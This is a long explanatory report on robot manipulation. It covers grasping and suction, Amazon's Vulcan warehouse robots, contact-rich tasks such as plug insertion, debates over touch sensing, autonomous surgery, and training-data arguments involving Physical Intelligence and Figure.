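Dex-Net, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, combined this mechanics with machine learning. For Dex-Net 2.0, published in 2017, the researchers used simulated objects to calculate which grasps would hold despite small errors in position and friction. They paired each grasp with the image a depth camera would have produced, then trained a neural network on millions of these pairs to predict whether a grasp would hold. On a real robot, the network scored many candidate grasps and the arm tried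 the best one. The robot no longer needed a model of the object in front of it, but the network's scores still depended on the friction values used in the simulation.

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes how Amazon replaced simulated outcomes with real ones for Robin, an arm that lifts parcels from a pile by suction. According to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*, Amazon trained the scoring model on more than 394,000 picks and then compared methods on about 1.16 million picks each. The best learned version succeeded 93.73% of the time, against 92.28% for a simple rule that aimed at the centre of the parcel, so it had almost a fifth fewer failures. Wang, Vanbaar and colleagues use the same approach for grippers with several suction cups in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal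 Learning of Pick Success*.

Suction avoids much of the two-finger problem. A pump lowers the pressure inside a soft cup, and the air outside pushes the cup and the object together. The force is the pressure difference multiplied by the area, so a cup 4 centimetres across with a pressure difference of half an atmosphere can in theory hold about 60 N. The cup needs only one exposed face, so it can pull a book out of a tight row. But the face has to be fairly flat and airtight, which rules out mesh and loose knitwear. Hudson and colleagues note that suction can also pull boxes apart and crease a book when the cup grips the cover.

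A general policy such as π0.5 doesn't calculate contact points or forces, but the movements it learned from recordings may include a suitable squeeze for similar objects. A robot can sometimes manage without measuring force. After training on more demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using vision alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household test tasks says he had thought both tasks would require force sensing.

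It can't yet do this reliably. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the company's average success rate across those tasks at about 52%. The paper also reports that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person and that nobody had shown it opening other locks. In the PhAIL picking test, too, general policies were much slower than a teleoperator. Warehouses that already use picking robots mostly rely on purpose-built systems, which Rivière and Denain say work well because the tasks are simpler.

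### Amazon's Vulcan

Vulcan is the most thoroughly documented of these systems. It is the name of two machines, one that puts goods into storage and one that takes them out. Both work on fabric pods, tall shelving units divided into bins about 30 centimetres square. Each bin holds up to ten unrelated items behind elastic bands. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, at speeds comparable to those of its staff.

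The stowing machine barely has to choose a grasp. A person unpacks each delivery crate, rejects damaged goods and anything unsuitable for the robot, such as liquids, and lays the rest on a conveyor, each item with its shortest side upright. One person can feed three robots this way. Another machine turns the item to the right angle, and the conveyor slides it between two paddles fitted with belts. A separate arm pulls the elastic bands aside. If the bin is crowded, the robot pushes the contents over with a thin aluminium plank before the paddle belts feed the new item in.

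Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, with people checking every outcome:

| Outcome of the attempt | All attempts | Item placed in free space | Other items pushed aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stowed, but still safely in the gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

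In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor and a design target of 300. At that pace, the defects in the last row come to about a dozen an hour for each robot. If an item is still in the gripper, the robot loses only time, because it can try again elsewhere, but a person has to deal with any item that is dropped or damaged.

Contact with other objects causes many of the problems. The elastic bands sometimes got in the way and flung an item back out. A soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, sagged and slid to the floor. The toy was too squashy for the force sensors to register this clearly. Book pages folded back when they hit a neighbouring item.

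About a tenth of the damage came from crushing light boxes. Amazon says publicly that the paddles adjust their grip to an item's size and shape, but Hudson and colleagues report that the system used a fixed clamping force of 80 N. By the two-finger formula, 80 N would hold a stationary item of more than 3 kg even at μ = 0.2, whereas a 100-gram box would need only about 2.5 N. Hudson and colleagues expect that setting the force by weight would prevent most of this crushing. This problem is easier than the wet cup because a wide range of forces will usually hold a light box without crushing it.

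The picking machine has less control over what it has to handle. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes how software screens requests before a pod arrives, using photographs of the bins and records of each item's weight and size. The software sends human pickers the requests that look too hard for the machine. The system aims to accept up to 80% of requests.

At the station, an arm lifts the bands and a camera on a second arm photographs the bin. The software outlines each item, estimates whether anything is blocking it, and finds the target by comparing the outlines with earlier photographs of the product. It looks for flat patches on the target and generates about 1,000 possible positions for the suction cup. It discards those that would cause a collision or touch another item, and ranks the rest by rules that favour even contact near the middle of the target.

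Once the cup touches the item, a pressure sensor shows whether it has sealed. If it hasn't, the robot picks a new spot, up to three times. The camera tracks everything in the bin ten times a second. Vulcan pulls items out sideways, so gravity doesn't hold the other items in place as it does when a robot lifts something out of an ordinary bin. Another item can come out too, and the robot has to detect it and put it back.

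BTW Media reports that from January to March 2025, the robot attempted 5,157 of the 6,561 requests that reached it and completed 4,690. It therefore grasped well when it made an attempt, succeeding 90.9% of the time, but it completed only 71.5% of the requests, mainly because it passed 19.4% of requests to people when it couldn't open the bands or find a safe pick. The 71.5% shows how much work the robot takes off people, but it excludes requests the software had already refused. If the software accepted the full 80%, the robot would complete about 57% of all requests.

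The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) that when the robot stops trying to pick an item, the system releases the pod and reassigns the request, and a mobile robot carries the whole pod to a human picker. The order still goes out, but the extra trip can add to congestion on the floor.

Rivière and Denain are more positive. They cite Vulcan as a production system for varied goods and, based on interviews with roboticists, put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%. That may be right for simpler jobs such as unloading cardboard boxes, or if a safe refusal doesn't count as a failure. Amazon's counts are better evidence for Vulcan in early 2025, and they show much lower reliability.

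Amazon has had time to improve the machines since then, but it has expanded their use cautiously. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, who runs its robotics business, said the company had more than a million robots but only thousands of arms that handle goods or parcels directly. 虎嗅网 also reports that he expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* describes Vulcan as working on the top and bottom rows of the pods. Staff have to climb a stepladder or crouch to reach these rows, so a robot is useful there even if people keep handling the rest.

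Nobody steers or approves Vulcan's individual movements, so it is already a counterexample to the strong form of the claim about oversight, at least for this job. But people choose the items it handles, do the work it does not attempt and pick up what it drops.

### What changes in a kitchen

Amazon simplified the robot's task in advance. The warehouse keeps a record of what should be in each bin, with approximate weights and dimensions, so the robot rarely has to identify an item without prior information. The pods have a standard layout and stand in front of fixed lights. Because the stowing arm always starts and finishes in known places, Hudson and colleagues could calculate about 300,000 collision-free paths in advance. Each picking station has five robot arms, several with tools made for a single step. Rivière and Denain add that Vulcan works in an area without people.

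A kitchen offers few of these advantages. The robot can't look up how much tea is left in a mug, or whether someone has just rinsed it. The mug may be under a pan in the sink, and if it is full, the robot must keep it upright. In the warehouse, almost any secure hold will do because the item only has to reach a conveyor, but in a kitchen the robot must choose a grip that suits what it will do next. A robot handing someone hot tea should leave the handle free, and one loading a dishwasher needs to keep its fingers out of the rack. If the robot drops a mug of hot tea, it may scald someone nearby.

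Refusing is also less useful at home. Amazon has human pickers on the same site who can take over difficult requests, and each picker serves many pods. If a household robot refuses to pick up a wet cup, the job falls to an on-call remote operator or to the owner, who bought the robot to avoid washing up.

Some things are easier for a robot in a home than in a warehouse. An Amazon warehouse stocks millions of products and keeps adding more, but a kitchen contains perhaps a few hundred objects, so a robot could learn its owner's cups one by one. Rivière and Denain point out that speed also matters less, since a robot can work while everyone is out. A household could copy Amazon's approach on a small scale by buying sturdy cups with handles and keeping fragile ones out of the robot's reach. But Rivière and Denain regard adapting to new objects and arrangements as the main obstacle, because people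 buy new pans and move the furniture, and don't want to retrain a robot each time.

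## Manipulation after the grasp: touch, soft materials and tight fits

A robot with a firm hold on a plug still has to get it into the socket. Roboticists call this contact-rich manipulation, meaning handling whose success depends on the forces between touching surfaces, as in inserting, folding or twisting. Amazon's Vulcan had much of its trouble when an item touched something else, even though it only had to put the item somewhere inside a bin. Inserting a plug requires more precision, often to within a fraction of a millimetre.

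### Why contact is hard to control

A position error of a millimetre is harmless while a robot hand moves through empty air, but against a hard surface it produces a force that can rise from zero to a damaging level in a few thousandths of a second. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second covers 1 mm in a hundredth of a second. π0.5, the household policy from Physical Intelligence, sets new joint targets only every fiftieth of a second, so the damage may occur before the next target is set.

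Surfaces also stick and slip. It usually takes more force to start a part sliding than to keep it sliding, so a stuck plug resists a growing push, then gives way suddenly, and the arm lurches forward. If a square plug can touch its socket at four corners, and each corner can be clear of the surface, stuck to it or sliding along it, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Geometry rules out some of them, but a push that works in one of the remaining combinations can jam the plug in another.

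Nearly identical images can require opposite movements, which is a problem for a policy that relies on cameras. A plug resting on the rim of a socket looks much like one that has just gone in. Pushing harder seats the plug if it has gone in, but may bend its pins if it is still on the rim.

### A plug 1 mm off target

Suppose a robot's hand is 1 mm too far to the left as it pushes a plug into a socket. The socket has a bevelled edge, so the plug slides in anyway, and the socket wall then holds it 1 mm to the right of where the hand is trying to put it. The arm, fingers and plug all bend slightly, like a spring. The sideways force is

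*F* = *kx*

where *x* is the mismatch and *k* is the stiffness of everything that bends, in newtons per metre. At a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the millimetre produces 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water. At 100,000 N/m it produces 100 N. That is more than the fingertips of current research hands can exert, so the plug may twist in the robot's grip even if nothing breaks. The plug also becomes harder to push in, because the wall's pressure adds friction.

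The simplest remedy is compliance, or deliberate softness. When one springy part sits on another, their stiffnesses combine as 1/*k* = 1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂, so the softer part dominates. A rubber pad of 10,000 N/m on an arm of 100,000 N/m gives about 9,100 N/m for the pair, and the force from the millimetre falls from 100 N to about 9 N. But a soft hand also sags under whatever it carries:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Sideways force from a 1 mm error | Sag under a 0.5 kg load |
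|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 N | 4.9 mm |
| 10,000 | 10 N | 0.49 mm |
| 100,000 | 100 N | 0.05 mm |

At 1,000 N/m the hand is very gentle, but it would miss the socket by 5 mm. In the 1970s, engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts worked around this problem with a device that fits between the wrist and the gripper and needs no sensors or software. Its springs let a part shift sideways or tilt as the hole guides it, but stay stiff in the direction of the push.

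Force control achieves something similar with a sensor and a program. The sensor measures the load at the wrist, and the controller moves the hand until that load matches a target, such as 5 N downwards and zero sideways. If the socket wall pushes the plug to the right, the hand moves right until the push stops. The correction always comes slightly after contact, so at the moment of impact the robot still depends on a slow approach and some physical softness.

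If the plug misses the opening altogether, the robot can search for it by pressing lightly and moving the plug in a widening spiral until it drops in. If the plug drops in whenever it passes within 0.1 mm of the right spot, the turns of the spiral can be 0.2 mm apart. The plug must then travel about π*R*²/0.2 mm to cover a circle of radius *R* mm. An initial error of 1 mm requires 16 mm of travel, or about 3 seconds at 5 mm a second, while an error of 3 mm requires 141 mm, or about 28 seconds. Better cameras shorten the search, and so would a sense of touch that let the robot detect which side of the rim it was pressing on.

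### Cloth and cables

Six numbers describe the position and rotation of a rigid plug, three for each. Cloth takes far more. A program that tracks one point per square centimetre of a bath towel has to follow about 10,000 points, or 30,000 coordinates. Cloth barely stretches, so the points are not independent, but a crumpled towel can still take a practically endless number of shapes, and its folds hide much of it from the camera. The robot holds the towel at one or two places, and gravity, friction and the stiffness of the fabric determine how the rest of it moves.

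In other ways cloth is easy for robots to handle. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a towel takes little force and needs only a simple pinching grip and a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. The robot can see whether it has hold of an edge, and it can pull a corner and look again. Mistakes waste time but rarely break anything. This helps explain why robots already fold napkins and towels for commercial laundries. Clothes are slower work. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot takes about twenty times as long as a person with an inside-out T-shirt.

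Cables combine the difficulties of cloth and plugs. A cable sags and twists as the robot moves, and can turn the plug in the robot's grip just as the plug has to line up with the socket. Shoelaces pose a similar problem. Rivière and Denain describe a DeepMind robot that laced shoes about four times slower than a person. It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000. GR-RL, a system from ByteDance, got laces through eyelets in 83% of attempts and was about five times slower than a person. Neither company showed its robot lacing other shoes.

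### Brooks's argument about touch

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks argues that humanoids trained mainly on video will not become dexterous. He starts with the human hand, which has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register force.

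He illustrates their importance with two videos from the Swedish laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

Brooks then argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to encode those signals, which drew on how people hear, see or write. Speech programs, for example, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots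 on video of people doing tasks, which does not record forces. People who teleoperate robots to record demonstrations feel little of what the robot touches.

He also doubts that robots should learn a policy that maps each sensor reading to a movement, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, given these problems and the years it takes to turn a laboratory result into a product.

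The match videos support him only in part. Without touch in her fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. She took four times as long, which is close to the three- to fivefold slowdown that Rivière and Denain report for robots doing precise insertions. But she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and a lifetime of touch had taught her what a good grip looks like.

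Brooks's history of machine learning is also open to challenge. He credits its success with images to convolutional networks, whose structure imitates part of the visual system. Many newer networks, including π0.5, drop most of that structure and cut the picture into patches. Large datasets can apparently replace some of the built-in design, although someone would first have to collect them for touch. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he reports that investors have asked him why humanoids won't replace its robots.

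His forecast is only about humanoids and profit, but his argument is broader. If a wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers learned to use keys without any sense of touch, his argument would be weaker, even though the forecast could still come true.

### Better touch sensors, and robots that do without them

Touch is becoming easier to record. In one common type of sensor, which grew out of research at MIT, a tiny camera points at the back of a soft, coated pad while lights shine across it. When an object presses into the pad, the camera photographs the dent. These sensors can resolve details of a few hundredths of a millimetre, while the ridges of a fingerprint are about half a millimetre apart. Because the output is a picture, engineers can store it and feed it to the image networks they already have. This partly supplies the encoding that Brooks finds missing.

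But fine detail is only part of a sense of touch. Two such fingertips cover a small part of a hand, an ordinary camera is too slow to catch rapid vibrations, and soft pads wear out. Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are far behind cameras, and are more expensive and delicate. Brooks sees some promise in university experiments. In one at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed rigidly about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches, while the person feels some of the force through the joints.

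Robots with no touch sensors posed a more direct challenge to Brooks. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household tasks, many of which he chose because he thought they would be too hard for a robot with only cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of them within months. They managed the key and peanut butter tasks without force sensing, and turned a sock inside out with simple grippers. In Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson concedes that he was wrong to think the sock task needs a hand with many fingers. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

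His explanation is that a camera on the wrist makes forces visible, by showing the rubber fingertips squashing or the knife pressing into the bread. Force is proportional to how far the rubber bends (*F* = *kx*), so a policy that has learned how stiff the rubber is can estimate the force from the bend. A push of 5 N bends a fingertip with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m by half a millimetre, which a nearby camera may well pick up. The same push bends a fingertip of 100,000 N/m by only a twentieth of a millimetre. Vision should therefore work best with soft things such as bread, and worst when both the gripper and the parts are hard.

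*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own account, reports an average success rate of 52% and average progress through the tasks of 72%, so the policies often failed with much of the job done. The company does not say how many attempts those averages are based on. Most tasks took under nine hours of new demonstrations. The robots worked without a person steering them, but they needed a metal tool to peel an orange, and they could not attempt the inside-out dress shirt task because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

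The company also did not show that the skills carry over to new objects or settings. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training covered only those particular locks. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. A comparison model that Physical Intelligence trained without earlier robot data failed at every task, so a large amount of such data made up for the missing sense of touch.

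These results refute the claim that such tasks require a sense of touch. Touch might still help, since some of the failures may have come from forces that the cameras missed. A fair test would train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations, with touch signals for only one, and try both on unfamiliar locks.

The answer also matters for oversight, because a remote operator who takes over from a robot usually has only its camera images to work from. Holson notes that there is no good standard way to let the operator feel the forces on the robot. If the robot failed because it couldn't feel a plug jamming, the operator can't feel it either.

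### Connectors in the laboratory and at CATL

Electrical connectors are a stricter test than peanut butter, because the parts are hard and the fit is tight. Rivière and Denain cite a laboratory robot that inserted a USB stick and HDMI, DisplayPort and Type-C connectors with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. They don't report how many attempts it made or whether people helped. All four connectors were rigid, so the result is weak evidence that the robot could insert a plug on the end of a loose cable. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and removed them again. No robot has yet connected the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the view is poor.

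CATL, a Chinese maker of electric car batteries, claims to have gone much further. In December 2025 it announced that humanoid robots called Xiao Mo were working on a production line in Luoyang. According to Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*, the robots connect high-voltage test plugs to finished battery packs. Pandaily's *World’s First* reports that they succeed more than 99% of the time, match the pace of experienced workers and produce three times as much in a day. If the robots are no faster, the extra output presumably comes from longer hours.

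The plugs hang on flexible wiring, so if the figures are right, this is far more impressive than the laboratory result. But the figures are CATL's own. Monika, in *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*, attributes the account to a company press release, and Yicai Global reports that CATL's founder has backed Spirit AI, the start-up that makes the robots. Caixin Global (2025) says the robots are being tested. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many plugs the 99% covers, how often staff stepped in, and how the robots do with battery packs they were not trained on. Pandaily says they adapt to variations in the incoming parts, but adapting on one factory's production line is much easier than working in a new factory.

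Xiao Mo's success may also depend on more than vision. According to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*, the robot adjusts its force as it handles the wiring. This fits Brooks's view that force matters. The robots also avoid complex human-like hands, which fits Holson's discovery that simple grippers can do more than he expected. If CATL showed that the robots pay for themselves, the robots could be a serious counterexample to Brooks's forecast, depending on how much skill he counts as minimal dexterity.

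### Surgery on soft tissue

Surgeons work with tissue that is soft, wet and easy to tear. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot operated on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. The robot carried out one phase of gallbladder removal, 17 steps of gripping, clipping and cutting, on organs that were already outside the animals' bodies (DeepLearning.AI, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*). ZME Science incorrectly reported that it had removed the gallbladders.

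The system controls a da Vinci, a surgical robot that a surgeon normally operates by hand. Every three seconds, a planning network processes the latest camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". If something is going wrong, it produces a correction instead, such as "move right arm to the right". A second network turns the words into about two seconds of movement. The researchers trained both networks on about 17 hours of recorded operations on tissue from 34 pigs. The recordings included moments when the surgeon changed course, which gave the networks examples of recovery.

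The robot made mistakes during the operations and corrected them itself. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time, so the perfect overall score depended on the robot being able to try again after a poor movement. It can try again when tissue slips out of a gripper, but not after cutting in the wrong place.

The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, and it paused for people to load clips and change tools. DOTmed reports that the researchers also varied the robot's starting position and used blood-like dyes to change how the tissue looked, which is a modest test of whether its skill transfers to new conditions. They did not test it on a living body, where tissue bleeds and moves with each breath. Eight operations is also a very small sample, since a robot that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of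 succeeding in all eight.

The networks worked from images and words, with no force readings. On most da Vinci machines the surgeon can't feel the tissue either, and judges how hard the instruments are pulling by how the tissue stretches. Experienced surgeons can evidently do delicate work by sight, which suggests that touch isn't essential, although they also know from other operations how tissue feels.

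Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) moved on to living animals in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and trained a policy that removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits. The policy could switch on the cutting instrument's electric current only if several conditions were met, including a closed jaw and an interlock under an operator's control. The researchers capped the robot's speed at 50 mm a second, while the surgeon's instruments had reached 110.

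Yee and colleagues corrected for delays in the sensors, which reduced the error in the recorded depth of the instrument from 2.7 mm to 1.4 mm. In simulation, policies trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 81% of runs, against 19% without the correction. They also found that the designs that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to behave less safely when controlling the simulated robot.

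In the live operations, the surgeon supervised and pressed a key to move the policy from one phase to the next. The robot would have needed to recognise the phases itself to work alone, but the program for doing this from video had stopped working properly with the new endoscope. Yee and colleagues also found that training the policy on dead tissue beforehand changed none of its decisions in the live animals. That is a reason for caution about SRT-H, whose perfect record comes entirely from organs outside the body.

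## Training data for physical skill, and the case that the gap will close soon

The gallbladder robot learned one phase of one operation from about 17 hours of recordings. A robot that could do whatever a household or workshop needs would have to learn thousands of jobs, and nobody has recorded human or robot movement on the scale of the text used to train language models. A well-known argument, based on an estimate of this shortage, implies that robots will need people's help for decades. In 2026, three companies published results that count against it.

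### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that one person would take about 100,000 years to read all the text on the internet, as he explains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). At 250 words a minute, day and night, that is about 13 trillion words. Language models learned from roughly that much text, and robots have no comparable supply of training data.

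A robot that runs without pause gathers one year of experience a year. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, the sum is:

100,000 years of experience ÷ 1,000 robots = 100 years

Real robots don't run continuously. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a humanoid from the company Figure worked about 1,250 hours during a ten-month trial at a BMW plant. If one robot did all of that work, it was running 17% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 robots would need nearly six centuries to collect the training data.

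A bigger fleet would shorten the wait, but the number of hours doesn't measure how useful the data is. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. If each recorded itself continuously, together they would collect 100,000 years of data in about a week. Nobody would expect those recordings to produce a general-purpose robot, because most of these machines repeat a few programmed movements. Even the humanoid at BMW spent its 1,250 hours placing more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding.

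A year of reading and a year of movement are also different units. At 50 sets of about 18 targets a second, π0.5 outputs about 28 billion numbers a year, over 200 times the number of words in a year of reading. But each set is almost the same as the one before, while a page of text may condense months of someone's experience. Goldberg believes that robots are harder to train and will need more than 100,000 years of data. They might equally need less, since nobody knows how much movement data is equivalent to a year of reading. People learn both to talk and to use their hands in under twenty years, so the 100,000-year figure measures how much data one training method used rather than how much a skill requires.

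π0.5 and similar models also build on networks already trained on web data, so robots do not start from nothing. The start-up Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours (57 years) of recordings, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. GEN-1 still became highly reliable at several simple jobs.

### Teleoperation, video and robots at work

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data. While a person steers, the robot records its camera images and joint positions together with the commands that followed, which is the relationship a policy has to learn. The recordings usually leave out what a hand would have felt. They also show the job done more slowly than the operator could do it by hand, which Generalist attributes to signal delay, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback. Goldberg objects that the work is tedious and slow, with eight hours of work yielding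 eight hours of data. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, operators would cost about $17.5 billion for 100,000 years of data, not counting the robots.

Video of people is cheaper, and contributors can film it anywhere. Figure pays people to record their chores and jobs through an app called Index. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years a day. At that rate, it would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. At the hundredfold higher rate it is aiming for, it would need less than seven months.

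Figure had paid contributors $15 million after four months. That is about $3 for each hour of video if uploads ran at the full rate throughout, and probably more because they presumably started slowly. This estimate also counts the poor, fraudulent and repetitive clips that Figure later removes. Uploads may be harder to increase than the target suggests. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a later column by Леви in Kommersant, reported 35 minutes of video a second from over 86,000 weekly users. Users had almost doubled from the 44,000 in Figure's announcement, but uploads had grown by only a sixth.

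Goldberg objects that video doesn't give the detailed motions, and working out three-dimensional movement from flat pictures is, he says, very hard. Video also doesn't record forces, and a human hand has a different shape from a gripper. Generalist avoids some of these problems by having people wear low-cost recording devices as they work. Its newest model can also learn from someone using a pair of hand-held grippers, according to Bai's *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (2026). The person still feels the object and moves at a natural speed, while the recording shows what a gripper has to do.

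Robots already at work record their successes and failures in the conditions they will continue to face, and customers pay for much of this data collection. But the robots only collect data on jobs they can already do well enough for customers to buy, and a robot won't learn to make beds by sorting parcels.

### Why simulation helps walking more than handling

Simulation provides the most hours of training data for the money. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained the part of its humanoid's controller that handles balance in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even at real-time speed, 200,000 environments would generate 100,000 years of experience in six months. Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for running and acrobatics, but he says it doesn't seem to work well for useful tasks done with the hands.

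The most important object to simulate for walking is the robot itself, and its maker knows the length and weight of every part. The feet touch a floor that is usually hard and fairly flat. A program can score each attempt by checking how far the robot went and whether it stayed upright. Engineers don't know the exact floor friction, load or motor strength to simulate, so they vary them from one run to the next until the policy learns a gait that works across the whole range. If a real step lands slightly wrong, the robot can correct it with the next one.

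Robots have to handle objects their makers have never measured. When a stiff arm pushes a plug into a socket, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the simulated shape can change the force by 10 N. The same error in the simulated floor wouldn't matter for a walking robot. Simulating cloth means tracking thousands of moving points, and each new chore needs its own simulated objects and test of success.

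Varying the unknowns in simulation also helps less. No amount of simulated practice will produce a single grip force that suits both a wet and a dry plastic cup. The policy has to detect whether the cup in the robot's hand is wet, so the simulator must also reproduce how wetness looks or feels.

Robots can still learn some handling skills in simulation. Dex-Net, which Goldberg's own laboratory built, learned to choose grasps from simulated examples, but grasping a rigid object is simpler than threading a cable. Robots may learn more skills this way as simulators improve. For now, the optimists' best results depend mainly on recordings of real people and robots.

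### π0.7: a new arm and an unfamiliar appliance

Optimists mainly argue that robots don't need to practise every job in every place, because skills can transfer to objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence released its strongest evidence for this in April 2026 with a new model, π0.7.

The company wanted to train on nearly all its recordings, including clumsy demonstrations, failures and runs by older policies. An ordinary policy trained on this mixture tends to average good technique with bad. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labelling recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify a fast run with a quality score of 5 and no mistakes. A separate image model can also generate an image of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later,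 which the policy uses as a goal.

As Ai and colleagues added slower and messier laundry demonstrations, the model with labels kept improving, while the model without them could get worse. Removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Goldberg's count of years doesn't account for the effects of labels or task variety.

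The researchers then tested π0.7 on two long, heavy industrial arms. They had recorded people folding laundry with small, light arms, but had no laundry recordings for the heavy ones. π0.7 folded shirts with the heavy arms 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who also knew the task only from other robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts with the heavy arms. The policy also adapted its technique to the new arms. People using the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 brought the heavy arm's gripper straight down, which suited that arm's position better.

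This is impressive evidence of transfer between bodies, though π0.7 had been trained extensively on folding. The human operators were also new to that machine, so their score would probably rise with practice.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test that came closer to a new task, in which a robot was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and didn't finish the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planning part of the system on these coaching sessions, and it gave the instructions itself about as successfully as the person had. The coaching still required a person, but only to speak, which takes less skill and equipment than steering the robot's arms by teleoperation.

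It is hard to say how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related examples in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain what is missing from such a large collection. They report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data and 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Physical Intelligence ran all these tests itself.

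### Helix 2.5: thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested its humanoid robots in unfamiliar homes. On 17 September 2026, it announced that robots running its Helix 2.5 model had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes around San Francisco. The company had collected no data in any of them.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules. In the living rooms, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. Each towel had to end up with its four corners within an inch of one another. Figure gave no credit for partial success, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person intervened for safety. It used one fixed version of the model for each chore and made no adjustments between homes.

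Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви. An otherwise identical model that was not trained on the Index recordings completed about 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). With 420 attempts, chance alone would shift the 56% figure by only about five percentage points either way, so it is much more precise than most measurements in robotics.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning without prior examples. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, points out that the term applies to the homes and objects but not the chores, which Figure had taught the robot elsewhere. The result is still an advance, because the previous model, Helix 02, relied on data from the places where it would work.

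The comparison with 9% is of limited use because that model started from random settings. Helix 02, like π0.5, built on a pretrained network. Figure has shown that training on video of people is far better than no pretraining, which answers part of Goldberg's doubt about video. To show that this video is also better than the usual starting point, Figure would need to run the same 420 attempts with a model built the usual way.

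Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. If a robot leaves nearly half its chores incomplete, someone at home still has to finish them.

### From GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

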